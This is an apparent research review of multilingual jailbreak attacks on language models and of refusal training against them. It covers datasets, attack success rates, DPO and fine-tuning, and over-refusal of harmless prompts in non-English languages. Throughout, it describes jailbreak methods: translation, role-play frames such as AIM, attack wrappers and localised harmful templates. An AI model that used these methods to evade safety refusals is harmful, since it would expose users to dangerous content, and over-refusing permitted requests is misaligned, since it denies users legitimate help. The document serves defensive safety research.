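# Training Language Models on Multilingual Jailbreak Prompts: Gains in Robustness and the Risk of Overfitting to Known Attacks

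## Why refusals learned in English can fail in other languages

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, and they do most of this training in English. The resulting refusals carry over only partly to other languages. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that ChatGPT refused to answer a question about hiding self-injury when asked in English or Chinese, but tended to give unsafe answers in Thai and Swahili. One remedy is to add harmful prompts in many languages to the training data, together with the replies the model should give. This might help with those prompts. Whether it helps with prompts outside the training data is less clear, and depends partly on how a model learns languages and refusals, which happens at different stages of training.

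A model learns its languages during pretraining, when it processes an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web, and learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Nobody labels the languages or teaches the model their grammar. It gains some ability in each language in the text, and more in those with more text. Deng and colleagues sort languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages: high-resource above 1%, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. Bengali is low-resource by this measure despite having about 285 million native speakers, because the term describes how much text is available. Other studies use different thresholds.

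After pretraining, a model will continue almost any text, including harmful text. Developers therefore teach it to refuse by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Some examples pair a harmful prompt with a refusal for the model to imitate. Others pair the prompt with both a refusal and a compliant answer, and training makes the refusal more likely and the compliant answer less likely. Developers draw all these examples from a training pool of harmful prompts and the replies they want. If the pool is entirely in English, fine-tuning includes no refusals in other languages, such as Bengali.

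In adversarial training, an attack procedure searches for prompts that make the current model fail, developers train the model to refuse them, and the search repeats on the updated model. Repeating the search provides new failures to train on, whereas the model soon stops failing on a fixed set of prompts. But the model only trains on failures that the attack procedure can find, so a procedure that only rewords English prompts will never find a failure in Yoruba.

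### Understanding a request without refusing it

Deng and colleagues attribute the language gap to safety training that does not properly regulate the multilingual ability a model gained in pretraining. They connect it with what Wei and colleagues, also in 2023, called mismatched generalisation, where a model's abilities extend to some domain but its safety training does not. Wei and colleagues also described a second kind of failure, competing objectives, where a prompt makes a model's other goals, such as following instructions, conflict with its safety. A plain request in Swahili looks like mismatched generalisation, while an elaborate role play in English looks more like competing objectives.

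Refusals learned in English partly transfer to other languages. If a model represents a Swahili request internally in much the same way as its English equivalent, a refusal learned on the English request should apply to the Swahili one without extra training. If the refusal partly depends on English wording, it will transfer for some requests and not for others. The 2023 results fit this partial transfer, since even in low-resource languages most harmful prompts did not get a harmful answer.

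Not all of those harmless outcomes were refusals, though. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models on 400 English prompts and their translations into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Most of the models refused the translations less often and had a higher attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. In Yoruba, however, the models were limited mainly by poor comprehension, and much of their apparent safety was a failure to engage with the request at all. The risk therefore seems greatest when a model understands a language well enough to help but has not learned to refuse in it. If so, better pretraining in a language could temporarily make a model less safe in that language, unless refusal training keeps up.

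The mismatch can also cause too many refusals. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) describes a model that refused unsafe prompts about equally well in every language, but refused 6.4% of harmless prompts in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other eleven languages. Extra refusal training is an obvious way to make this over-refusal worse.

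### Translated requests and jailbreak prompts

The literature uses "jailbreak" for two kinds of prompt. A direct request states plainly what the user wants. A jailbreak prompt in the strict sense is worded or framed to get a safety-trained model to answer, for instance by asking it to play a character who has no rules. Either kind can be translated, and much of the evidence on "multilingual jailbreaks" concerns direct requests that were translated but not otherwise disguised.

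Deng and colleagues tested plain harmful prompts and deliberate jailbreaks separately. Their dataset, MultiJail, holds 315 harmful English prompts, 300 from a collection Anthropic made by testing its own models and 15 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. Native speakers translated each prompt into nine languages, three from each resource level. In the unintentional scenario, the researchers sent these prompts unchanged, as an ordinary speaker of the language might. In the intentional scenario, they combined the same prompts with AIM, a well-known English jailbreak text that mixes role play and explicit instructions. They translated the replies into English and had GPT-4 grade them, after checking that its grades agreed closely with those of human raters. Irrelevant or incoherent replies did not count as unsafe.

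| Unsafe replies (%) | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request, English | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Direct request, high-resource languages | 4.34 | 3.60 |
| Direct request, medium-resource languages | 11.32 | 4.13 |
| Direct request, low-resource languages | 14.92 | 10.16 |
| With AIM, English | 72.06 | 28.25 |
| With AIM, mean of the nine other languages | 80.92 | 40.71 |

The upper rows show the study's most cited result, that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely as those in high-resource languages to draw harmful content. An attacker who can try all nine languages and needs only one success succeeds even more often, on 44.76% of requests to ChatGPT and 27.30% of requests to GPT-4. Machine-translated prompts worked as well as native speakers' versions, or slightly better.

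But the unsafe rate differs much more between the upper and lower rows than between languages. In ChatGPT, moving a direct request from English to a low-resource language added about 14 percentage points, while adding AIM in English added more than 71. With AIM, the resource level of the language hardly mattered. Translating AIM itself into the target languages lowered the average unsafe rate from 80.92% to 58.66%, with the largest drop in the low-resource languages, perhaps because ChatGPT could no longer follow the instructions. Training on translated direct requests therefore addresses the smaller of the two weaknesses, at least as they stood in 2023.

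Confusing results for direct requests with results for prompts that add the AIM jailbreak can distort comparisons over time. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) tested newer models on MultiJail's direct requests, found low rates of harmful replies, and concluded that translation alone had become less effective. It gives the earlier study's rate for Swahili as 83.49%, but that figure almost certainly comes from the prompts with AIM attached. For direct requests, ChatGPT's rate averaged 14.92% across three low-resource languages and was 28.25% for Bengali, one of the three, so the Swahili rate could be at most about 16.5%. Models may well have improved, but by much less than a fall from 83% would suggest.

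The best-known figure comes from *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), which reports that translating direct harmful requests raised the chance of getting past GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. The 79% is for a combined attack using several low-resource languages, so it is more comparable to the 27.30% for an attacker with nine tries than to the rate for any single language.

An attack form is a way of presenting a harmful request, whatever the request asks for. Role play and plain translation are two examples, and language can supply others. *Minionese*, a benchmark in 18 languages, finds different patterns of weakness for standard translation, switching languages within a prompt, writing a language in another script, and the stilted wording typical of translations. Training a model against one of these attacks may therefore reveal little about how well it resists the others.

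### The gap in current measurements

The 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 are now old. The broadest recent measurement is in *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026), which tested ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Of the prompts a model answered safely in English, the mean share that drew an unsafe answer in translation ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

The bypass rate counts only prompts that a model answered safely in English, which separates the effect of translation from unsafe behavior the model shows anyway. Suppose one model gives unsafe answers to 2 of 100 harmful prompts in English and 22 in Hausa, and another gives 40 and 45. The unsafe rate rises by 20 points for the first model but only 5 for the second, because the second was already unsafe in English. If 21 of the first model's 98 safe answers become unsafe in Hausa, and 15 of the second model's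 60, the bypass rates are 21% and 25%, so the second model is no more robust to translation than the first. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), apparently an earlier account of the same study, describes a group of models like the second, whose unsafe rate rose by less than 6 points outside English because it was high in every language.

A conditional bypass rate can be high even when there is no language gap. A model that answered a random fifth of harmful prompts in every language would have a rate of 20%. Attributing the rate to translation therefore also requires knowing how often the same prompt gets an unsafe answer when it is repeated in English. The choice of conditioning also affects how models compare. Migone used three schemes to estimate the same quantity from the same responses, and nine of the ten models changed rank between them. Bypasses also clustered in certain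 language families, but the ordering of the families is confounded by failed translations. The differences between models within that pattern remained under every control.

There are two other reasons for some caution. According to a press release (Welo Data, 2026), Migone is a vice-president at Welo Data, which sells multilingual training data, so the company has an interest in the gap being large. The models also probably date from 2025 or earlier, because Welo Data (2025) had already announced results for ten models and 79 languages in November 2025.

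Smaller studies mostly find smaller gaps. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 75 harmful prompts in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3%) in the other five languages, though zero out of 75 is still compatible with a true rate of about 4%. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which relied on human judgements, found safeguards only slightly weaker outside English, with protection against jailbreaks the weakest. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), Olmo-32B gave harmful answers to 4.1% of test prompts in English and 17.6% in Albanian, while Qwen-27B stayed below 1% in both. The gap is sometimes reversed. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo, 2026) found 22 of 61 model configurations more vulnerable in English than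 in low-resource languages. Many models are therefore less safe outside English, but the gap varies too much between models for a single figure to be informative.

### The proposal to widen the pool

When refusals fail in languages that the training never covered, a natural response is to add those languages to the training. Huang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Large Language Models with Multilingualism*, suggested doing so through adversarial training. They built on a method by Mazeika and colleagues that keeps refreshing its pool of attacks while the model trains. They proposed using multilingual jailbreak methods to supply some of those attacks, which would make the pool more diverse and, in their view, more useful for training. They thought developers could apply adversarial training during pretraining or fine-tuning, and expected it to strengthen multilingual models "at the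 root".

The survey called the idea feasible but did not test it. There is a decent argument for it, because an attack procedure that can change the language can reach failures that an English-only search cannot. But ten translations of one request still ask for the same thing in the same framing, and a model could learn to refuse all ten without getting any better at recognising a harmful request it has not seen. Translation will also miss harms that exist only in one language. Huang and colleagues mention "uso", a word that is insulting only in Basque, and doubt that training in other languages would transfer to such cases. They also remark that hand-written jailbreak prompts tend to be narrow, static and easy to defend against, which is a reason to be wary of a training method whose success has been shown only on such prompts.

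Two questions remain. Does training on a multilingual pool make a model more robust than a comparable amount of training in English alone? If so, does the improvement extend to attacks that use a language, request or attack form not in the pool?

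## How a multilingual pool of harmful prompts is built

The answers to both questions depend on what the training pool contains, and a large pool can still have little variety. One way to track variety is to describe each prompt by its seed *s* (the original harmful prompt it derives from), its language *ℓ* and its attack form *a*. A pool cell is one combination of the three, written (*s*, *ℓ*, *a*). For example, if a seed asks for a phishing email, the plain English request, its Hausa translation and a Hausa role play built around it occupy three different cells, while two Hausa wordings of the plain request share one.

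Developers can fill these cells by translating English prompts, having a model generate prompts in the target language, asking native speakers to write them, or building templates that a model translates and completes. The methods differ in cost and in which of *s*, *ℓ* and *a* they vary. The second difference probably matters more for what a model can learn from the pool.

### Translating English prompts

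Machine translation changes a prompt's language but keeps its seed and attack form. It is cheap and gives every language the same requests, so researchers can directly compare a model's behavior across languages. Rough translations are less of an obstacle than they might seem, since machine translations in MultiJail worked about as well as native speakers' versions.

A safety-trained language model may also refuse to translate a harmful prompt, which *How I Aligned Your Model* lists among the main obstacles to producing such data at scale. Translated prompts tend to keep their original setting, so a request about an American extremist group is still about that group in Ukrainian. And a jailbreak prompt can keep its meaning in translation but stop working as a jailbreak, as happened to some extent when Deng and colleagues translated AIM.

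*One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) filters out translations that have lost either their meaning or their effect. A language model writes three translations of each English prompt and translates each one back into English. The filter scores how well each back-translation matches the original from 1 to 5 and drops any translation that scores below 4. It then tests the remaining translations for effect. A harmless prompt passes if the answers to the original and the back-translation agree closely, and a jailbreak prompt passes if a model gives a harmful answer to the translated version. The best passing translation enters the pool, and if none passes, the pool has no version of that prompt in that language.

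This second test removes many prompts. Jiang and colleagues translated 270 jailbreak prompts and 270 harmless prompts from English into ten languages, mostly South Asian, for a maximum of 2,700 translations of each kind. Leaving out the English originals, the finished dataset has 969 jailbreak prompts and 1,962 harmless ones, or about 36% and 73% of the maximum. The researchers attribute the difference to the requirement that jailbreaks still work. The remaining jailbreak prompts are useful for refusal training because they have all worked on a model, but the filter also discards harmful prompts that might have worked on a different one.

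To measure the filter's value, Jiang and colleagues trained a detector, a small classifier that flags jailbreak prompts before they reach a language model. They tested it on 330 jailbreak prompts and 330 harmless prompts in eleven languages. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are jailbreaks, recall is the share of jailbreaks that the detector flags, and F1 is their harmonic mean.

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
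|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.972 | 0.106 | 0.191 |
| Plain translations | 0.950 | 0.985 | 0.967 |
| Filtered translations, headline run | 0.997 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Filtered translations, mean of five runs | 0.980 | 0.966 | 0.973 |

Only 30 of the 330 jailbreaks were in English, and a detector trained on English alone caught about 35. Training on plain translations raised the number caught to about 325, with around 17 false alarms. The headline result for filtered translations, 321 caught with one false alarm, comes from the best of five runs. The 95% confidence interval for the mean F1 with filtering is 0.964 to 0.982, which includes the 0.967 for plain translations. Filtering probably reduces false alarms, since the interval for its precision (0.966 to 0.994) lies above the 0.950 for plain translations, but the detector seems to miss a few more jailbreaks.

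Almost all of the gain therefore comes from having other languages in the data at all. Even that gain looks inflated, because the English-only baseline was unusually weak. The same underlying model reached an F1 of 0.635 on English data when Jiang and colleagues trained it without their additional training objectives. These results are for a classifier, which only labels prompts, so they may not carry over to a model that has to refuse some prompts and answer others.

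### Writing prompts in the target language

A model that writes harmful prompts directly in the target language can avoid wording that sounds translated and can, in principle, invent new seeds. It may also refuse, for the same reason it may refuse to translate. If it complies, the patterns in its writing will appear in the prompts for every language.

MSafeTemp, the dataset ETH Zurich researchers released with *How I Aligned Your Model*, is a small-scale example of this. Its prompts start as translated templates, but a model writes the paraphrases and details in each language. Many of the prompts are role plays or fiction, so the model had to name the characters. The most common name, "Elena", appears in 30 of the 35 languages the researchers could check. The 20 most common names make up 16.4% of all name choices, and several, such as Elara and Kaelen, are typical of fiction by language models.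 The researchers doubt that this affects safety, because the harm in a prompt does not depend on the character's name. That seems reasonable here, particularly as the names also occur in harmless prompts, but similar repetition could occur in details that matter more.

People who use a language in daily life can write prompts about harms that neither a translator nor a model would think of. Collecting these prompts takes time and money, and few people want to do the work. The ETH Zurich researchers credit the Aya red-teaming set, from *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* by Aakanksha and colleagues (2024), with broadening the range of languages in human-written data. *Amplify Initiative* (2025), a Google project, used an Android app to collect 8,091 adversarial queries on themes such as misinformation in seven languages, including Luganda, Swahili and Chichewa.

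A more recent effort, GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, has 4,216 tests. GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, ran it as a competition with Zindi, a platform for data-science contests. According to meganomaly (2026), in *Final Scores Are Live*, the organisers' post on the results, the benchmark covers 18 African languages as well as prompts that mix languages. Swahili accounts for a third of the tests, while the ten smallest languages and the mixtures together account for about 210. tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* (2026) presents the benchmark as the work of native speakers in eight languages, but both parts of this description are doubtful. GSMA lists those eight only as the top languages, and their shares add up to 95%.

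The contest's participants may not all have been native speakers of the languages they used, since it was open to Zindi's community of more than 100,000 people in over 180 countries (MWC Barcelona, 2026). The rules in Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026) required an English version of every prompt, so some participants may well have written in English first and then translated. Fluent speakers probably wrote many of the prompts, but this is an assumption.

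The 320 participants submitted 42,329 attacks, and the organisers kept about 10% of them for the benchmark. As meganomaly explains, software first removed invalid entries and near-duplicates, including copies of the sample template. Language models then scored each attack on a 20-point rubric that included evidence of failure and cultural specificity. Finally, an attack had to produce the harmful behavior reliably when the organisers repeated it.

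The last test is easier to pass when the model under attack is weaker, and some of the models were very small. Zindi assigned Zulu and Afrikaans prompts to InkubaLM-0.4B, which has about 0.4 billion parameters, and Swahili prompts to a model with about 2 billion. A prompt that reliably defeats one of these might not work on a larger model. The benchmark does cover a wide range of attacks, with 39 techniques, of which role play is the most common at 12.9%. However, it is meant for testing, and a developer who trains on it can no longer use it to measure progress.

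### The MSafeTemp pipeline

Templates are meant to combine the scale of translation with some of the local content of native writing, without the refusals or the cost. MSafeTemp starts from two sets of English seeds. The first contains 2,500 harmful prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset. All but 10 are jailbreak prompts in the strict sense, often long role plays or invented research scenarios. The ETH Zurich researchers expanded this set into 44 languages. The second set contains 200 direct requests from HarmBench, a standard test of refusals. The researchers expanded it into 60 languages and used it only for evaluation.

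The pipeline first replaces the harmful terms in a seed prompt with placeholders, each standing for one to three words. For example, one HarmBench seed is a request for a message encouraging students to bully a classmate. Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, replaces the students, the bullying and the classmate with placeholders labelled as a target group, a harmful activity and a victim. A safety-trained model is much less likely to refuse to process the resulting abstract template. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI, checks that the template makes sense on its own and that filling in the placeholders would make it harmful again.

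Gemma then translates the text around the placeholders, and GPT-OSS checks the meaning, the language and the position of the placeholders. If GPT-OSS finds an error, Gemma corrects only the faulty passages, in up to three rounds. Gemma also writes two paraphrases, so that each seed has three templates in each language. At the end of this stage, 99.5% of the WildGuardMix templates were valid.

Next, Gemma refills the placeholders, producing up to five prompts from each of the three templates. It writes out every prompt in full because inserting words into a template would break the grammar of languages with case endings, noun classes or particles. In one German version of the bullying seed, the message encourages local football fans to harass the opposing team's referee.

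A separate branch localises the prompts. For almost every language, Gemma writes a "cultural card" that lists local groups, organisations, historical events, public figures and sensitive topics, and Gemini Flash, another Google model, corrects it. A judge model then decides whether an item from the card fits a template. The item must match the type of placeholder, make historical sense and not swap victim and perpetrator. Only 28% of the WildGuardMix templates passed this check. The localised German prompt asks for a message urging the Identitarian Movement, a far-right group, to harass "passport Germans", a slur for naturalised citizens. Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, refused all five versions with generic terms but complied with this one. The localised request is also considerably worse than harassing a referee, so the example changes both the culture and the severity.

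All of these prompts go to a final judge, which scores them on harmfulness, language, coherence and faithfulness to the original framing, and rejects about 1% of the generic versions. Earlier versions of the judge sometimes described a prompt as harmful in their reasoning and then returned the opposite verdict, so the researchers now ask for a separate yes or no on each criterion and combine the answers in code. They dropped an automatic grammar check after an audit in German found that most of the errors it flagged weren't real.

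The pipeline also fills the same templates with harmless terms to produce prompts that a model should answer. The judge accepted only 52% of the harmless candidates from WildGuardMix and 61% of those from HarmBench, and about three quarters of the rejected HarmBench candidates were still unsafe. The method relies on replacing a few terms to remove the harm, but some of the harm often seems to remain in the template. For example, a request to justify discrimination in hiring is hard to make harmless by changing which group is discriminated against.

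Safety experts who spoke the languages made 600 judgements on a sample of the prompts. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones. On average, they rated the prompts 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.46 for cultural fit, though Greek scored only 3.38 and 3.23. The bigger limitation is that they checked only eleven languages, Chinese and ten European ones, with one or two raters for each. Nobody in this study checked the prompts in Yoruba, Amharic or Bengali, where both the translator and the judge are likely to be weaker.

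### Counting prompts and counting harms

The researchers reserve 2,000 of the WildGuardMix seeds for training and keep the other 500, with everything derived from them, for testing. With 44 languages and up to 15 harmful prompts per seed and language, the training part can hold up to

2,000 × 44 × 15 = 1,320,000 harmful prompts.

The pool also contains localised and harmless prompts, which bring the total to about 1.47 million. Nearly all the seeds already have a jailbreak framing, which translation keeps. If paraphrases count as the same attack form, the harmful prompts cover 2,000 × 44 = 88,000 combinations of request, attack form and language. Each combination has up to 15 prompts, for a maximum of 1.32 million, all derived from 2,000 harmful requests. With 30,000 seeds and one prompt per seed in each language, a pool would also have 1.32 million prompts but cover 15 times as many requests.

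The figure of 2,000 is approximate, because refilling a template can change the request and some seeds resemble each other. In Ukrainian, one seed about monitoring people who bully others online became a request about monitoring political dissidents. Of the 2,500 seeds, 260 have a placeholder for a protected group and 344 have one for a professional persona, which suggests that certain targets and framings recur. Crime and explicit content together make up 62% of all rows.

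The researchers do test whether the refilled terms are repetitive, and mostly they are not. About 71% of the terms in the harmful WildGuardMix prompts are distinct within their language, or 64% if one merges words with the same first five letters to allow for inflection. They also calculate an effective number of terms,

N_eff = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of placeholders filled with term i. If four terms are equally common, N_eff is 4. If one of them takes 97% and the others 1% each, it is about 1.2, because the rare terms add so little. For the localised terms, the median across languages is only 21, since each card has between 19 and 68 entries. In Swahili, five entries account for 77% of the localised terms. So localisation adds content that translation could not, but not very much of it.

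These measures concern the details of the prompts, and a pool made from a single seed could do well on all of them. The African benchmark may well be more varied than MSafeTemp in its number of seeds. Its organisers removed near-duplicates, so most of its 4,216 tests should count as separate seeds. That would be about twice as many seeds as in MSafeTemp's training part, although the benchmark has less than a three-hundredth as many prompts.

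Cells also help show what a test holds out. MSafeTemp is split by seed, an important safeguard that keeps translations and paraphrases of training prompts out of the test set. But the 500 test seeds come from the same collection as the training seeds, so their languages and many of their attack forms also appear in training. Good results on them would show that a model can handle new requests, but would give much less evidence about how it handles new attack forms.

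### What the different variants reveal

In *How I Aligned Your Model*, the researchers also ran the prompts on existing open models and used a judge model to decide which answers were harmful. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for the HarmBench prompts, which are all direct requests. "Refilled English" means prompts that went through the template process without translation.

| ASR on HarmBench prompts (%) | Original English | Refilled English | Translated | Localised |
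|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 11.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5 | 6.8 | 10.1 | 12.2 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 5.3 | 13.0 | 6.0 |

Olmo is the clearest case of refusals that do not transfer to other languages. It gave no harmful answers to the 200 original requests, but gave them to 13.7% of the translated ones. The template process can be ruled out as the cause, because Olmo gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of the refilled English prompts. Its rate of harmful answers does not closely follow the amount of text in each language. The rate was 2.4% in French and 25.8% in Albanian, but it was also higher in Greek (24.4%) and Hungarian (21.9%) than in Zulu (15.2%).

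Llama shows the opposite pattern, with its highest average in English. However, 5 of the 7.7 points between its original and translated rates disappear when the prompts are refilled in English, so most of the difference is not due to language. But Llama's rates in Yoruba, Nepali, Japanese and Bengali were all above the 13.0% for the original English prompts. A developer who looked only at the average might conclude that Llama needs no multilingual data, which would be wrong for those four languages.

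Translation affected more models on the 500 WildGuardMix test seeds, almost all of which are jailbreak prompts. Translated prompts succeeded between 2.4 and 4.4 times as often as the originals against Olmo, Gemma and both Apertus models. Llama was again more vulnerable in English, while attack success rates for Qwen and GPT-OSS stayed at or below about 0.5% throughout.

In comparisons on matching templates, localised prompts lowered the ASR for most of the models and raised it for Apertus-8B. When the researchers held the wording fixed and changed only the terms, local and generic terms succeeded about equally often, but on partly different requests. The two sets of successful requests had a Jaccard index of 0.40 to 0.45, which is the number of requests in both sets divided by the number in either. For example, if each kind of term succeeded on 100 requests and 60 of these were the same,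 the index would be 60/140, or about 0.43.

Local terms may expose a separate kind of weakness to some extent, but success also varies a good deal between generic terms. In the HarmBench tests, templates that succeeded with some terms and failed with others produced at least 83% of all harmful answers. Two different sets of generic terms might therefore also overlap imperfectly, and the overlap of 0.40 to 0.45 is evidence of a cultural effect only to the extent that it is lower than the overlap between two such sets. The safer conclusion is that a pool should try several terms per template. Against Apertus-70B, 12.3% of the HarmBench templates succeeded when only one term was tried, compared with 29.9% when success with any available term counted.

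Paraphrases of the WildGuardMix seeds succeeded more often than the main translated template against all seven models, by up to 3.7 points. On the HarmBench seeds, their pooled success rate was lower for six of the seven. The researchers argue that paraphrasing a one-sentence request mostly restates it, whereas paraphrasing a long jailbreak prompt changes the framing that makes it work. A paraphrased direct request would then stay in the same cell, while a paraphrased jailbreak may move to a neighbouring one with a slightly different *a*. If so, paraphrases are more useful in a pool of jailbreak prompts than in a pool of translated direct requests.

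The number of attempts matters too. Each HarmBench seed has about 870 generic descendants across the 60 languages. For Olmo, Llama and Apertus-70B, at least one descendant succeeded for every request that the model had refused in its original form. For Qwen, this was true of 42% of such requests. About 0.4% of attempts on Qwen succeeded, so if successes were independent, well over 90% of requests would have had at least one. The successes must therefore cluster on certain requests, which is another reason to think that new seeds add something to a pool that more variants of old seeds cannot.

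Finally, a developer can place a finished prompt inside an attack wrapper, a reusable text around the request that is meant to get it past a model's refusals. Wrappers change *a* but not *s* or *ℓ*. The researchers put localised requests into ten wrappers from PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source tool for testing AI systems. This raised the success rate per attempt for Llama and the Apertus models (to 31.8% for Apertus-8B), with no clear gain for Olmo or Qwen. Qwen also refused 31.1% of harmless requests in the same wrappers, compared with 3.5% of harmless HarmBench prompts without a wrapper, so at least some of its refusals seem to depend on the wrapper rather than the request.

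## Refusal training on a fixed multilingual pool

The simplest way to use a pool is to fine-tune a model on it once, without searching for new attacks as the model changes. Most experiments on multilingual refusal training do this. They differ in the languages they include, the training method, and the replies they teach the model to give. The training method and the replies can determine whether the model becomes safer at all.

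### Imitating refusals and preferring them

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate refusals. Given a harmful prompt *x* and a refusal *y*, training lowers the loss

L_SFT = −log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes *y* in reply to *x*. A model writes one token at a time, so this is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in *y*, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss would be zero if the model were certain to write exactly *y*, and it rises as *y* becomes less likely. Harmful answers do not appear in the formula. They become less likely only because the refusal takes up more of the total probability.

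Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of replies, here a preferred refusal y⁺ and a rejected compliant answer y⁻. The loss is

L_DPO = −log σ(m), where

m = β [log (π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log (π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x))].

Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before training, and σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)) turns the margin *m* into a number between 0 and 1. The margin grows when the refusal becomes more likely, or the compliant answer becomes less likely, than in the frozen copy. The constant β scales these changes, so with a larger β the model can reach the same loss while staying closer to the frozen copy.

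Suppose β is 0.1, and the frozen copy gives the refusal a log-probability of −40 and the compliant answer −30, so it strongly prefers to comply. At the start of training the model and the copy are identical, so *m* is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training raises the refusal to −30 and lowers the compliant answer to −40, then

m = 0.1 × [10 − (−10)] = 2,

and the loss falls to about 0.13.

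Each pair's effect on the model is proportional to 1 − σ(*m*), which drops from 0.5 to about 0.12 in this example. This is why the model soon learns little more from a fixed pool. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. If the refusal had fallen to −45 and the compliant answer to −55, *m* would still be 2, even though both replies had become less likely. The lost probability would go to replies outside the pair, such as a refusal in another language.

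### Early experiments

Deng and colleagues proposed Self-Defence, an early version of multilingual refusal training. It starts from a few human-written English examples, some pairing harmful prompts with refusals and others pairing ordinary questions with helpful answers. The model writes more English examples like these, translates them all into each target language, and then trains on the whole set.

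The researchers tested this training on ChatGPT with a very small pool. They translated 50 English pairs, 30% of them harmful, into the nine other languages of MultiJail, which made 500 pairs in total. The pool covered only about 15 distinct harmful requests, each in ten languages. After three passes over these examples, the mean unsafe rate in the nine languages fell from 10.19% to 3.95% for direct requests, and from 80.92% to 60.00% for requests with the AIM jailbreak attached.

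Without an English-only run for comparison, it is hard to know how much the translations contributed. A second experiment helps separate the effect of the refusals from that of fine-tuning in general. Deng and colleagues varied the harmful share of the pool and tested each model on 30 MultiJail prompts per language. They measured usefulness as the mean accuracy on XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and X-CSQA, a set of common-sense questions.

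| Harmful share of the pool | Safe replies, direct requests (%) | Safe replies, with AIM (%) | Usefulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.33 | 37.00 | 46.67 |
| 30% | 93.00 | 34.00 | 41.39 |
| 70% | 95.33 | 69.00 | 40.83 |
| 100% | 97.67 | 83.67 | 35.28 |

The refusals clearly helped against direct requests. Against AIM, the model trained on a pool with 30% harmful prompts did no better than the one trained on a pool with none. Both gave far more safe replies than the original ChatGPT, whose replies were safe about 19% of the time on the full set of prompts. Most of the improvement against AIM in the main experiment may therefore have come from fine-tuning itself, perhaps because it made the model follow AIM's long instructions less closely. Larger shares of refusals did protect against AIM, but they reduced usefulness further.

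The drop in usefulness comes mainly from XNLI, where accuracy fell from 40.00% to 23.33%. XNLI has three possible answers, so random guessing would score about 33%. A model that scores well below this has probably stopped giving valid answers to some questions, which is different from no longer knowing the answers. Deng and colleagues suspected that their refusals were too brief and suggested more detailed replies that explain the danger and discourage the user.

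A year later, Aakanksha and colleagues compared training methods on a larger and more varied pool. They took 100 seed prompts per language from their Aya red-teaming set, half about "global" harms and half about "local" harms that require some cultural knowledge to recognise. Cohere's Command R+ wrote variations on these seeds. Command R+ and a second Cohere model then answered the prompts, and GPT-4 chose the better answer in each pair. The resulting 5,457 pairs were in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic.

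The researchers trained Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model, on three mixtures. One had 60,000 general examples and no safety data, one had only the 5,457 safety pairs, and one combined these pairs with 30,000 general examples, making it about 15% safety data. With the last mixture, supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers reduced harmful replies by 56.6% relative to the original model. Adding DPO afterwards gave a similar reduction of 54.7%, but the resulting model's general answers beat the original model's in 71% of comparisons, up from 67.4% with supervised fine-tuning alone. Applying DPO directly to the original model worked less well on both measures.

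GPT-4 judged all of these replies, and it was much more lenient than native speakers. On a sample rated by both, GPT-4 found 30.8% of replies harmful before supervised fine-tuning and 11.2% after, while the native speakers found 56.7% harmful before and 25.6% after. Both sets of ratings show a drop of more than half, but by the human ratings, about a quarter of the fine-tuned model's replies were still harmful.

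The most surprising result is that training only on local harms reduced harmful replies to prompts about global harms more than training on global harms did. With DPO after supervised fine-tuning, the reductions were 77.8% for local harms, 66.2% for global harms, and 64.3% for both together. The local seeds may have been more varied or more difficult, although a single comparison is not strong evidence for this. The main comparisons do not include a model trained only on English, so this study also leaves open how much the other languages contribute.

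### RefusEU

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) test this more directly in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They built RefusEU, a dataset in twelve European languages: English, German, Italian, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. They used models to write harmful prompts in each language from the same list of 14 harm categories and ten styles, including role play, slang and appeals to authority. The prompts therefore share topics and styles across languages but are not translations of one another.

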